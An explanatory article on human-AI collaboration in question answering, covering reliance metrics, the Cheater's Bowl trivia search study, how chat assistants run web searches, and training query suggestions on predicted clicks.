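# Human-AI collaboration in question answering: when model suggestions help or mislead human searchers

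## How people search with a model's help, and how reliance is measured

In human-AI collaboration on question answering, a person and an AI model work together on a question that has a checkable answer, such as a trivia question or a factual question about health or law. The person searches, reads and gives the final answer, while the model suggests search queries, answers or both. Today the model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. Researchers have studied this with trivia experts, paid online participants and ordinary users of search tools. They mostly want to know whether people answer correctly more often with the model's help than without it, and when the help does harm.

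### The search loop

Most searches for an answer run in a loop. A person turns a question into a query, scans the results and reads one or two of them. Then they either settle on an answer or write a new query using what they have learned. For example, someone might want to know which blind composer taught the pianist who commissioned Ravel's concerto for the left hand. A first query about the concerto leads to the pianist, Paul Wittgenstein. A second query, about Wittgenstein's teachers, leads to Josef Labor, and a page that mentions Labor's blindness confirms the answer. Evidence is text like this that supports or contradicts a candidate answer.

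In this loop, a model can suggest a query, which the person may run, edit or ignore. It can also suggest an answer before the person gives a final one.

Bad queries and bad answers from a model do different damage. If the model proposes a query about the teachers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, Paul's brother, the results concern a philosopher, and the person notices after wasting one turn of the loop. Some bad queries return results that look more relevant, but the person can still read and judge them. If the model instead proposes the answer "Theodor Leschetizky", it sounds right because Leschetizky did teach Paul Wittgenstein, and a person who accepts it has no reason to search further. The person would discover that Leschetizky was not blind only by checking, which means consulting a source other than the suggestion itself.

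Some experimental evidence suggests that an answer can end a search. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions with prewritten replies from a fictional model. Participants could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. They wrote a follow-up 65.3% of the time when the reply was a wrong answer with no explanation, but only 27.6% of the time when the same wrong answer came with one. The rate for right answers with an explanation was almost the same, at 28.2%. Nobody received a reply to their follow-up, so the experiment measured whether people wanted to keep asking, not whether they actually kept searching.

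### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance here means letting a model's suggestion determine one's final answer. Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance is failing to adopt a right one when one's own answer is wrong. Agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of final answers that match the suggestion, whatever the reason.

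Schemmer and colleagues turned the idea of appropriate reliance into two numbers. They look at three things for each question: the person's first answer, the suggestion, and the person's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of the eight the suggestion merely confirms the first answer, and the paper sets these aside, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. The other four yield two ratios:

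- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the number of times a person moved from a wrong first answer to a right suggestion ÷ the number of times the first answer was wrong and the suggestion right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the number of times a person kept a right first answer against a wrong suggestion ÷ the number of times the first answer was right and the suggestion wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1. On this scheme the under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR and the over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR.

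In their own experiment, two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. In the group that saw plain advice, accuracy went from 55.50% alone to 53.94% with the advice. This shows little except that the advice did not help, while the ratios show how people responded to it. RSR was 71.87%, so people mostly kept their right answers. But RAIR was only 29.59%, meaning they rejected about seven in ten of the classifier's corrections. A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. RAIR in that group was 38.87%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and RSR was about the same.

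Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who claims to be 90% sure of each of 50 answers gets about 45 of them right. Kim and colleagues measured confidence on a seven-point scale, which does not translate into percentages, but a mismatch is still clear in their data. Participants who saw only the model's answer were right 67.2% of the time when the model was right and 21.8% of the time when it was wrong, yet their average confidence was higher when the model was wrong (4.92) than when it was right (4.55).

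Complementarity means that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate if it achieves complementarity, whatever the mix of RAIR and RSR. Neither group in their experiment achieved it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a person answers 200 questions, sees a model's suggested answer to each, and may then change their own answer. At first the person is right on 80 questions and wrong on 120. The model is wrong on 20 of the 80 questions the person got right, and right on 70 of the 120 the person got wrong. For simplicity, the example assumes that when both are wrong they give the same answer, and that the person never changes an answer that matches the model's.

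| First answer | Suggested answer | Questions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 56 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |
| All | | 200 | 132 |

The person drops a right answer for a wrong suggestion 4 times and rejects a right suggestion 14 times, so RSR (16/20) and RAIR (56/70) are both 80%. The final score is 132 out of 200, or 66%, compared with 40% for the person alone and 65% for the model alone (60 + 70 = 130 right answers).

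This counts as complementarity, but only by two questions. If the person had rejected 17 correct suggestions instead of 14, the pair would have scored 129 and failed the test. Because such a small change in behaviour can reverse a yes-or-no verdict when the margin is small, the two ratios are worth reporting beside it.

### Why the first answer has to come first

If an experimenter records only final answers, agreement with the suggestion can overstate reliance, because it includes answers people had already reached alone. In the example, 170 of the 200 final answers (85%) match the suggestion, but on 110 of those 170 questions the person had given the same answer before seeing it. The suggestion changed the answer on only the other 60.

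Studies of reliance usually have people commit to an answer before they see the model's suggestion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this method. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also used it in a live trivia tournament, where human teams had to agree on a guess before they saw their AI teammates' proposals.

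With this design, committing to an answer might itself change what people do next, for instance by making them stick to it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while others made their own prediction first. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, later reanalysed the data and thought the conclusion should be re-examined, because the best score participants could have reached also differed between the groups. It seems fair to treat the effect as unproven but not ruled out.

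The other option is to compare people who answer with the model to a similar control group who answer without it. The difference between their scores estimates the average net effect of the suggestions, but it doesn't show how often the model misleads people. In the example, a control group would score about 40% against 66% for the assisted group, a gain of 52 questions. The suggestions corrected 56 answers and made 4 right answers wrong, but 70 corrected and 18 made wrong would have produced the same gain.

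Kim and colleagues did not record participants' initial answers, and they measured reliance by agreement with the model. In a pilot, 50 people answered candidate questions from their own knowledge, and the researchers kept only the questions that fewer than half got right. In the main experiment, participants who saw a bare wrong answer gave the same answer 78.2% of the time. Since the questions were yes-or-no and most pilot participants got them wrong unaided, a large part of that 78.2% probably consists of people who would have been wrong anyway. The comparisons between types of reply are more reliable, because agreement with each type is inflated in the same way.

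### What the errors are divided by

Even with first answers on record, researchers have to choose a denominator, and the choice can change the message completely. The person in the invented example made 4 errors of over-reliance. Those 4 errors are:

- 20% of the 20 misleading suggestions, meaning wrong suggestions that met a right first answer;
- 5% of the 80 initially right answers;
- 2% of all 200 decisions.

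The model misled this person in one in five of the cases where a wrong suggestion could have done so, or one in fifty of all decisions. The first rate is more useful for judging how well the person resists wrong suggestions. The second is closer to what matters when deciding whether to deploy the system, because it also reflects how rarely such cases arise. Similarly, the person's 14 refusals are 20% of the 70 useful corrections and 7% of all decisions. Over-reliance and under-reliance are therefore equally common as shares of the cases where each could occur, but under-reliance is more than three times as common as a share of all decisions.

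Published rates of over-reliance also depend on which cases are counted. In the tournament, Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of 1.7% across all 666 cases, but 12.9% across the 62 in which the AI answers conflicted with the team's own.

The over-reliance figure is much higher still under a broader definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It includes every wrong final answer after a wrong suggestion, even when the person was wrong from the start. By this definition, the invented person over-relied on 54 of the 70 wrong suggestions, or 77%. Raees and Papangelis report that 10 of their 22 studies took the traditional view, 10 followed Schemmer and colleagues, and 2 used a third scheme. The labels can be hard to reconcile. When a person starts out wrong and adopts a right suggestion, the case is "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance"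 under the third scheme. The safest way to compare studies is to ignore the label and check which cases were counted and what the count was divided by.

Some studies also combine responses to right and wrong suggestions into one score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall gain therefore does not show that people got better at catching errors.

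### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the usual definition. That definition depends on whether each suggestion turned out to be right, when the person could only have known how likely it was to be right. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Over- and under-reliance are levels above and below that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. This separates following the model too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

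The invented example illustrates the difference. The person and the model disagreed on 90 questions, and the person followed the model on 60 of them, a reliance level of 67%. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have followed the model on 70, or 78%, and scored 150. Real people rarely have enough information to do that, so 150 is an upper limit. By this measure the person under-relied on the model and scored 18 below the limit. If all 60 switches had been well chosen, the score would have been 140, so 10 of the 18 lost questions come from switching too rarely and the other 8 from switching on the wrong questions.

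Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's advice. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, as the original paper had said, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Warning such people to trust the AI less would probably achieve little, and they would gain more from help in telling its good answers from its bad ones.

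All these measures work best when a suggestion is a single answer that is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that over-reliance is harder to measure with language models because their text is conversational and complex. For example, a reply may contain a right answer with a false reason. People can also suspend judgement by saying "I don't know", and an experimenter has to decide in advance how to count that. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies infer over-reliance from the final results of a task. In search, those results don't show whether someone who adopted a right suggestion copied it at once or read three sources first. To tell these apart, researchers need a record of the queries people ran and the pages they opened.

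## Cheater's Bowl: trivia players offered suggested queries and answers

For *Cheater's Bowl*, He, Mao and Boyd-Graber (2022) built an online game in which trivia players looked up the answers to hard questions on Wikipedia. They logged each player's queries, reading and final answer. Two question-answering models suggested queries, and one of them also suggested an answer. It is an early study in which searchers were shown both kinds of suggestion, although the models were far weaker than today's.

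The idea for Cheater's Bowl came from cheating in trivia competitions that moved online during the Covid pandemic. Some players used a search engine to find answers during play, and online discussions of the problem revealed that some of them enjoyed these quick searches. The researchers wanted to give players a harmless way to do this and to learn how skilled people search. They recruited 31 players from the trivia community, who played over a week. There was a $130 reward for top players and a $25 raffle.

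### The questions and the rules

Most of the questions came from Quizbowl, a trivia format in which each question is a series of clues to a single answer, hardest first. The researchers kept only the two hardest clues. A player started with one and could ask for the other. The rest of the questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions.

A multi-hop question requires the searcher to find one fact in order to know what to look for next. One question in the game asked for the home country of a 15-year-old religious leader who spoke at an event called Millennium '73. A player searched for "Millennium '73" and read that the event featured a guru named Prem Rawat. For the second hop, the player searched for "Prem Rawat", read that his father was an Indian guru, and inferred the answer, "India".

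Players could search Wikipedia with either of two retrievers, programs that find and rank passages for a query. BM25, a keyword method, scores each paragraph by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) uses a neural network to turn the query and every paragraph into vectors (long lists of numbers) and returns the paragraphs whose vectors are closest to the query's. DPR can find a paragraph that matches the query in meaning but not in wording, while BM25's results are easier to predict.

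Players used the keyword retriever for 87% of their queries. In a survey after the game, most said it met their expectations better because the Wikipedia page they had in mind was always the top result. DPR worked better with longer phrases. For a question about gemstones that mentioned an F. Scott Fitzgerald story, one player pasted in part of the question and got the page for "The Diamond as Big as the Ritz".

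Players began a search by typing a query or clicking on a suggested one. Clicking on a result opened the full Wikipedia page with the passage highlighted. Players could then select any text on the page and search for it, save it as evidence or submit it as the answer. They could also skip a question.

A correct answer was initially worth 100 points. Its value fell as a timer ran, and each clue reduced it by ten points. The timer lasted four minutes for Quizbowl questions and three for HotpotQA questions. Each piece of evidence a player saved added ten points.

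The scoring therefore rewarded both evidence and speed. He et al. do not give the rate at which points fell. If the 100 points fell evenly to zero over four minutes, players would lose ten points every 24 seconds, so a piece of evidence that took longer than that to find would lose them more points than its bonus added. Finding it could still help by making the answer more likely to be right, but a player who already felt sure had little reason to keep looking. Players also scored more by answering more questions. The top player answered 895 in the week, which would have taken about 45 hours even at three minutes each, so this player was probably much faster than the timer required.

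That player may account for as much as 31% of the data. After removing empty and repeated answers, the researchers had 2,545 answers to Quizbowl questions and 315 to HotpotQA questions. Only 13 of the 31 players answered 40 questions or more. The paper has no breakdown by player, and its averages probably describe the habits of a few very active people better than those of a typical player.

### How the models wrote their queries

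The suggested queries came from GOLDEN and IRRR, two models that Qi and colleagues published in 2019 and 2021. Both pick words from the question to use as a query, choose one paragraph from the results, add it to the question, and pick the next query from the combined text. They repeat this until they give an answer. GOLDEN's query must be an unbroken stretch of text, while IRRR can skip words as long as it keeps the rest in order.

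The resulting queries look very different from the players' own, as these first queries for three Quizbowl questions show:

| What the clue was about (answer) | Player | GOLDEN | IRRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| An element in compounds that Evans and others developed (copper) | Evans auxiliary | Evans et al. | Evans et al. developed bisoxazoline complexes element catalyze enantioselective Diels-Alder reactions |
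| Documents in a court ruling on censorship before publication (Pentagon Papers) | heavy presumption prior restraint | ruling on these documents, the Court | ruling documents Court held "heavy presumption" against prior restraint overcome |
| The director of a film that introduced the song "High Hopes" (Frank Capra) | high hopes song | director's films introduced the cheery song "High Hopes," | One director's films introduced cheery song "High Hopes" describes presidential campaign Grant Matthews |

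In the second row, GOLDEN's query is fairly short but omits every distinctive word in the clue, while IRRR's query includes those words along with almost all the others.

Players' queries averaged 2.67 words, compared with 7.03 for GOLDEN and 12.76 for IRRR. Nouns made up 67% of the words in players' queries, 51% in IRRR's and 42% in GOLDEN's, according to a chart in the anonymous review draft of *Cheater's Bowl*. Players tended to choose the most specialised term in the clue, the one most likely to have its own Wikipedia page. Identifying that term takes some knowledge of the subject.

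Most queries from both players and models reused at least one word from the question: 83.05% of players' queries, 84.61% of GOLDEN's and 99.75% of IRRR's. But 16.30% of players' queries had terms that were in neither the question nor anything the player had found, such as "auxiliary" in the copper example. Some players said in the survey that they added a subject word like "chemistry" to narrow the results. None of the models' queries had new terms, because the models could only reuse text they already had. Current search and chat systems can add new terms to queries.

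### Abandoning a failed search

The models' design also left them unable to recover from a bad result. One Quizbowl clue described a man who lost a presidential election in 1930 and seized power later that year in an army-backed coup. The answer was Getúlio Vargas of Brazil. IRRR's first query was "lost presidential election 1930 year seized power head army backed coup", and the results had no article about Brazil. IRRR had to choose a paragraph anyway and took one from the page on Olusegun Obasanjo, a president of Nigeria. Its next query was almost the same but with "Olusegun Obasanjo" added at the end, which made a page about Brazil even harder to find.

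A person who opened that page would have seen that Obasanjo was born in 1937 and gone back to the results. IRRR had no way to reject all of its results, or to drop a paragraph after adding it.

For another clue, players had to name the modern country once ruled by renegade Janissaries, who were Ottoman soldiers. The clue included the Janissaries' name, "dahije", and the fact that they massacred the country's elite, known as "knez", in 1804. One player searched for "knez" and then for "Knyaz", a related word from the first set of results. Neither search helped, because both words are common Slavic titles. The player then searched for "dahije", which led to a Wikipedia page with the answer, Serbia.

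He and colleagues call a series of linked queries a search chain. People could start a new chain at any time or follow several, while GOLDEN and IRRR could follow only one. The two examples show how the models could fail, but the researchers chose them and don't report how often players abandoned a chain or how often an irrelevant paragraph misled IRRR. We therefore can't tell how much of the models' error came from such failures.

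### Why players seldom used the suggested queries

Players rarely used the suggested queries. In the draft's figures, 4% of the queries they ran came from IRRR and 3% from GOLDEN. Players copied 57% straight from the question and 10% from evidence they had found, and they adapted another 21% from the question, the evidence, or both. The remaining 5% came from other sources.

Thirteen players replied to the survey. Most thought the suggested queries were sensible and could see why a model would produce them. Most also agreed that the queries sometimes retrieved relevant passages, but most did not find them useful. One player wrote that the suggestions helped mainly when they were a person's name, because the player could then scan the biography for a clue. Another looked at the suggestions first and used one if it seemed sensible. Fewer than half of the players replied, so the whole group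 may have had different opinions.

He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people want a query that puts the right page among the first two or three results, while a model can process a dozen results and needs only one to be useful. The second is that the models were worse than the players at answering the questions. The survey suggests that the game also played a part. One player explained that with limited time and a single correct answer, a few specific keywords felt safer than a long query that might bring up contradictory results. The same player said they used natural-language queries in everyday searches, such as how often to wash a car. The study can't separate these explanations, because every player saw the same kinds of suggestion under the same rules.

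The 7% total may also understate the influence of the suggestions. If a player read IRRR's 13-word query about the film director, noticed "High Hopes" in it and typed those two words, the query would probably count as copied from the question, which also contains them. The total could also overstate the influence if a player clicked on a suggestion they were about to type anyway. The researchers do not explain how they handled such overlaps.

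"Cheater's Bowl" also doesn't report whether players did better or worse on questions where they used a suggested query. Their low use of the suggestions shows what they preferred in this game, but not how accurate they would have been if they had used the suggestions more.

An earlier experiment had almost the opposite result. In *Human Question Answering Performance using an Interactive Information Retrieval System*, Smucker, Allan and Dachev describe a search tool they entered in a 2007 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Eight assessors used it to research 30 questions. For each question, the tool first showed the results of an automatically generated query. For example, a question about Hank Aaron's position on Barry Bonds's use of steroids produced the query "Hank Aaron Barry Bonds' steroids". The tutorial encouraged assessors to change these queries,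 but only two of the eight did, on three questions in total.

Smucker and colleagues suspect that the assessors didn't realise they could run their own queries, partly because a flaw in the interface disabled the search button until someone edited the query. They therefore don't take the assessors' use of the automatic queries as a sign that they liked them. The assessors also got the automatic query by default, whereas the trivia players had to click on a suggestion to use it. This may explain some of the difference in use, and the people and the questions may explain some too, so the low figure in Cheater's Bowl shouldn't be read as a general fact about how people treat suggested queries.

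### Giving IRRR a player's first steps

He and colleagues also tested help in the other direction, by letting IRRR continue a search that a player had started. They cut off a player's session at one of the queries and gave IRRR the question, up to two paragraphs that the player had already found, and the player's next query. IRRR then searched and answered by itself. The researchers compared its accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions when it started from scratch.

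| What IRRR received from the player | Questions | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with the player's steps | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query only | 1,122 | 44.21% | 50.45% | 70 |
| One paragraph and the next query | 462 | 38.10% | 42.42% | 20 |
| Two paragraphs and the next query | 195 | 27.69% | 37.95% | 20 |

The last column is derived from the percentages. The 195 questions are a subset of the 462, which are a subset of the 1,122. Players needed at least three queries on the 195, so these questions are harder on the whole, which probably explains why accuracy from scratch falls from row to row. The largest gain, 10.26 percentage points in the last row, amounts to only 20 questions.

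The researchers call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. They also don't say how many questions IRRR answered correctly from scratch but incorrectly with a player's help, so the net gains may hide some losses.

Players seem to have helped mostly by choosing better search words. On the questions that IRRR answered correctly only with a player's help, players copied or adapted 91.48% of their first queries from the question. IRRR had the same words available but selected worse ones. On the question about the film director, its long first query returned loosely related pages, and it added a paragraph from "Cultural impact of the Beatles" to its text. Its later queries built on that paragraph and went further off topic. When it started from the player's query, "high hopes song", it found the page for the Frank Sinatra song. That page names the film *A Hole in the Head*,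 which leads to its director, Frank Capra.

In some cases, though, the player had already worked out where to look. One chemistry question asked for something that scientists first observed directly in a superacid, an extremely strong acid. The player's first query was "George Olah", a chemist known for work on superacids, and IRRR found the answer, "carbocations", on his page. He et al. say that only a small proportion of queries revealed the answer or a shortcut to it.

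The way the researchers chose paragraphs may have given away more. When a player found several useful paragraphs at one step, the researchers gave IRRR only one, preferably the one the player's answer came from. If the player had found the answer early and kept searching to confirm it, IRRR could start with the answer already in its text. This may have inflated the results in the second and third rows. It can't have affected the first row, where IRRR received no paragraphs, so the gain from 44.21% to 50.45% is the best evidence that a person's query helped the model.

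The group states on a University of Maryland project page that the players' queries were better than those of the best systems of the time. The first row supports that for IRRR on these questions. The paper makes the broader claim that people can't get much from models' queries, while models clearly benefit from people's. The experiment tested only the second half, because IRRR had to use the player's query, whereas players could ignore IRRR's, and nobody measured how players would have done without suggestions. A fair comparison would need some questions with no suggestions, and perhaps others on which players had to start with a suggested query.

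### Players and IRRR compared

On the Quizbowl questions, players were right 56.58% of the time, compared with 44.21% for IRRR. On HotpotQA, IRRR led 79.02% to 71.43%. He et al. attribute the reversal to how HotpotQA was made. They argue that its synthetic questions lend themselves to straightforward searches, while Quizbowl questions better separate strong searchers from weak ones.

How the researchers selected questions also matters for the Quizbowl result. Before the game, they removed every question that a simpler model could answer with a single hop, so that the game would challenge computers as well as people. But a question that one model can answer is probably easier for another, so IRRR would probably have scored above 44.21% on an unfiltered set. Its suggestions would then have been right more often, and players might have had more reason to use them. Players could also skip questions,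 and the researchers left empty answers out of their totals. If IRRR had to answer every question, that gave the players a further advantage.

Players could see the models' queries and IRRR's answer, so the comparison is between IRRR and people with access to IRRR, not people working alone. On HotpotQA the players scored lower than the model alone, so they did not achieve complementarity. On Quizbowl they beat the model alone, but there was no group without suggestions, so there is no way to know whether they also scored higher than they would have by themselves.

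The HotpotQA gap shows some under-reliance. IRRR was 7.59 percentage points ahead of the players, so if both percentages cover the same mix of questions, IRRR was right and the player was wrong for at least about 24 of the 315 answers. In each of those cases, the interface offered a correct answer and the player submitted a different one. By the same reasoning, players were right and IRRR was wrong on at least 12% of the Quizbowl questions, so they didn't always copy IRRR. The true numbers could be much higher in both cases.

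### How often players accepted the suggested answer

The rules allowed players to submit IRRR's suggested answer straight away, although the game encouraged them to find evidence for it first. Neither the published paper nor the anonymous draft of *Cheater's Bowl* reports how often players submitted it straight away, which would be the most useful number in the study for anyone interested in over-reliance. He and colleagues say they release their data to the public domain, and the rate may be calculable from it. But the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, has a PDF and a video but no data file.

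The accuracy figures don't show how often players copied IRRR's answers. Suppose players copied its answers on a random share of Quizbowl questions and searched for the rest themselves. If they were right on 56.58% of the questions they searched for, their overall score is consistent with no copying. If they were right on 70%, they must have copied IRRR on about half of all questions to get the same overall score. The published results don't rule out either possibility.

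Even with the full logs, it might be hard to tell who had looked for evidence. The game automatically recorded paragraphs that a player read as evidence if, according to the draft, they contained words from the player's queries or answer. A player might skim a page, give up and submit IRRR's answer, and the log could still show evidence for it. Evidence that players saved by hand is a better sign of checking, but each piece earned them ten points, so they had a reason to save text even when they had no doubts about the answer.

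Players could check an answer simply by searching for it. A player who suspects that the answer is Serbia can search for "Serbia" and see whether the page mentions the dahije. Most survey respondents said they used this strategy, and it was one of the reasons they liked the keyword retriever, which reliably brought up the page for an exact name. The same check would work equally well on an answer from IRRR. He and colleagues write that the strategy helped players' accuracy, but they give no figures for how often players used it or how many errors it caught. They also recommend that future models check their own candidate answers the same way.

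A check like this only works if the player compares the page with the clue. Searching for "Olusegun Obasanjo" brings up his page whether or not he is the right answer, and he did lead a country, so the player has to notice that the dates don't fit. With a timer running, some players may have stopped once they saw the page, and the published results can't show how many.

Players also didn't have to commit to an answer before they saw IRRR's, so a match between the two doesn't by itself show reliance.

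## Suggested queries in current search and chat systems

Today's chat assistants use large language models, so they can word queries freely, unlike GOLDEN and IRRR, whose queries the trivia players mostly ignored. An assistant can offer a few follow-up questions to click on, and the user can ignore any that look unhelpful. It can also run its own queries in the background and show only an answer, in which case the user mostly has to judge the search by that answer.

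### Queries that assistants run themselves

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined such searches in the chat histories of 613 people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. European data-protection law entitles users to a copy of their data, so the participants requested their histories and donated them. The histories held 171,264 conversations, along with the assistants' searches and citations where the companies' exports included them. ChatGPT produced 87% of the replies that involved a web search.

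The assistants turned long prompts into fairly short queries. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The queries were still longer than the two to four terms people typically type into a search engine. The players' average in Cheater's Bowl was also within that two-to-four-term range.

One prompt led to an average of 4.55 queries on Grok, 3.07 on ChatGPT, 2.63 on DeepSeek and 1.80 on Claude. Claude ran one query at a time and could use the results to write the next, while the other three assistants often ran several at once. But when the researchers sent prompts to the companies' models without using the chat apps, only OpenAI's model ran queries in parallel. Whether an assistant does this therefore probably depends on both the model and the instructions the company gives it.

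In the first round of searching, about 80% of the query terms came from the conversation history and 30% from the latest prompt, so the categories evidently overlap. This makes sense because a user who has been reading about Paul Wittgenstein might type "who taught him?", and the assistant would have to get the pianist's name from an earlier message.

It is less clear how much search results shaped the assistants' later queries. Amani and colleagues write in their main text that these queries drew increasingly on the results, but they report in their appendix that the results supplied only a marginal share of the new terms on ChatGPT and Claude, and that only Grok used them substantially. The analysis excludes DeepSeek, whose exports did not show the queries, and it can't establish for certain whether a new term came from a page or from the model's own knowledge.

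Queries also became more specific from round to round. To measure this, a language model rated each query on how precisely it specified a time, a place and named entities such as people or organisations. For each of the three, a query scored 1 if it was more specific than the one before and 0 otherwise. A high average therefore doesn't mean the search was going well. When IRRR added "Olusegun Obasanjo" to its query about a Brazilian president, the new query would have scored 1 for entities despite being further from the answer, and dropping the name to correct the mistake would have scored 0.

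The researchers also tested whether searching improved the answers. They took 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT histories, half of which had originally led to a search, and sent them to four models released between February and May 2026. Each model answered every prompt twice, first with the option to search and then with search turned off. Another language model rated the factual accuracy of both sets of answers out of 5.

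| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Each row covers a different set of prompts, so the table doesn't show which model is most accurate. Three of the four models scored higher with search, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower. The rating model came within one point of the human raters' median on only 67% of the 30 answers checked, so Claude's small drop may be rating error.

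A user can't easily retrace these searches from the reply. In the donated histories, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, and Grok cited 1.8%. Across the histories and the test prompts, 14% to 53% of the claims in replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by a page that the search found but the reply did not cite.

### Training a model to suggest what people click

The simplest way to get clickable suggestions is to ask a language model for them. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on online shopping assistants, includes a prompt that asks for three short follow-up options. The prompt tells the model to guess three probable questions if the user's intention is unclear, to narrow the intention down if it is clear but broad, and to branch out if it is already specific.

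Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, describe a system for the AI assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu that also learns from clicks. Its input has five parts:

- the user's current query;
- the assistant's reply to it;
- the earlier conversation;
- a user profile, with details such as age and interests;
- queries that other Baidu users made in the same session as this query or a similar one.

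In one example, a 35-year-old interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. After the assistant replies, the system suggests "Does fasting improve insulin sensitivity?", "Best fasting methods for beginners" and "Fasting and muscle preservation tips".

Min and colleagues write the process as

(q₁, …, q_N) ~ π_θ(q₁, …, q_N | X)

Here X is the five inputs, q₁ to q_N are the suggestions, and π_θ is the language model with its current settings θ. Given X, the model assigns a probability to every possible list of N suggestions, and the system draws a list from that distribution. Because the model generates the suggestions together, it can avoid repeating one. For general questions, N is 3.

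Training changes π_θ so that lists likely to attract clicks become more probable. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a separate model to predict clicks, using 14 days of logs. For each suggestion, it estimates the probability of a click from the context and the suggestion's position in the list. Position matters because people click more on some places in a list than on others.
2. The suggestion model writes several candidate lists for the same context. The score of a list, r, is the sum of the predicted click probabilities of its suggestions. In an invented example, a list with probabilities of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 scores 0.25, and a list with 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 scores 0.09.
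3. The highest-scoring list that is varied enough becomes the preferred one. The rejected list comes from those that score more than two standard deviations below the average.
4. The suggestion model learns from the pair through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a preferred output more probable relative to a rejected one. Each pair has a weight of sigmoid(γ × (r_preferred − r_rejected)), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and γ is a constant. A wider gap in predicted clicks therefore has more influence on training. Further pairs, with similar click scores but different variety, teach the model to prefer the more varied list.
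5. The suggestion model now writes different lists from those in the original logs, so the click predictor may be less reliable for them. The researchers retrain the predictor, giving more weight to logged lists that the new model is more likely to write, and repeat the process.

Clicks enter the training mainly through the predictor, and this affected the results. The table compares four versions on the general-question task. The click-through rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users click, and changes are relative to the starting model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated relevance and diversity.

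| Version | Change in click-through rate | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 80.53 | 85.63 |
| DPO on raw clicks | −1.42% | 80.91 | 83.94 |
| DPO on predicted clicks | +60.15% | 91.15 | 65.73 |
| Full system | +70.36% | 94.60 | 86.04 |

Raw clicks were too noisy to help. Predicted clicks helped a lot but made the suggestions more alike, until the researchers also rewarded variety. The 70% figure is hard to assess because Min and colleagues say they ran large online tests but don't describe them. The test set they do describe contains 10,000 logged queries. If the figure comes from those queries, it must rest on predicted clicks, because the users in the logs never saw the new suggestions.

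*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that this kind of training gets real clicks. It reports a seven-day test of a similar system in Cici, a ByteDance assistant, with each version receiving 5% of user traffic. The best version raised the click-through rate by 34.03% compared with a model that only followed a written prompt.

### What a click shows

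Users choose from a few short suggested questions before the assistant answers, so their clicks can't reflect the quality of the answer. Training on those clicks gives a suggestion the same credit whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose an assistant has wrongly named Theodor Leschetizky as the blind composer who taught Paul Wittgenstein. It could then suggest "How did Leschetizky compose after losing his sight?" or "Was Leschetizky blind?" The first question sounds more interesting and might well get more clicks, but it assumes the error is true, while the second could expose it. A system trained only on clicks would learn to offer whichever question people clicked on more.

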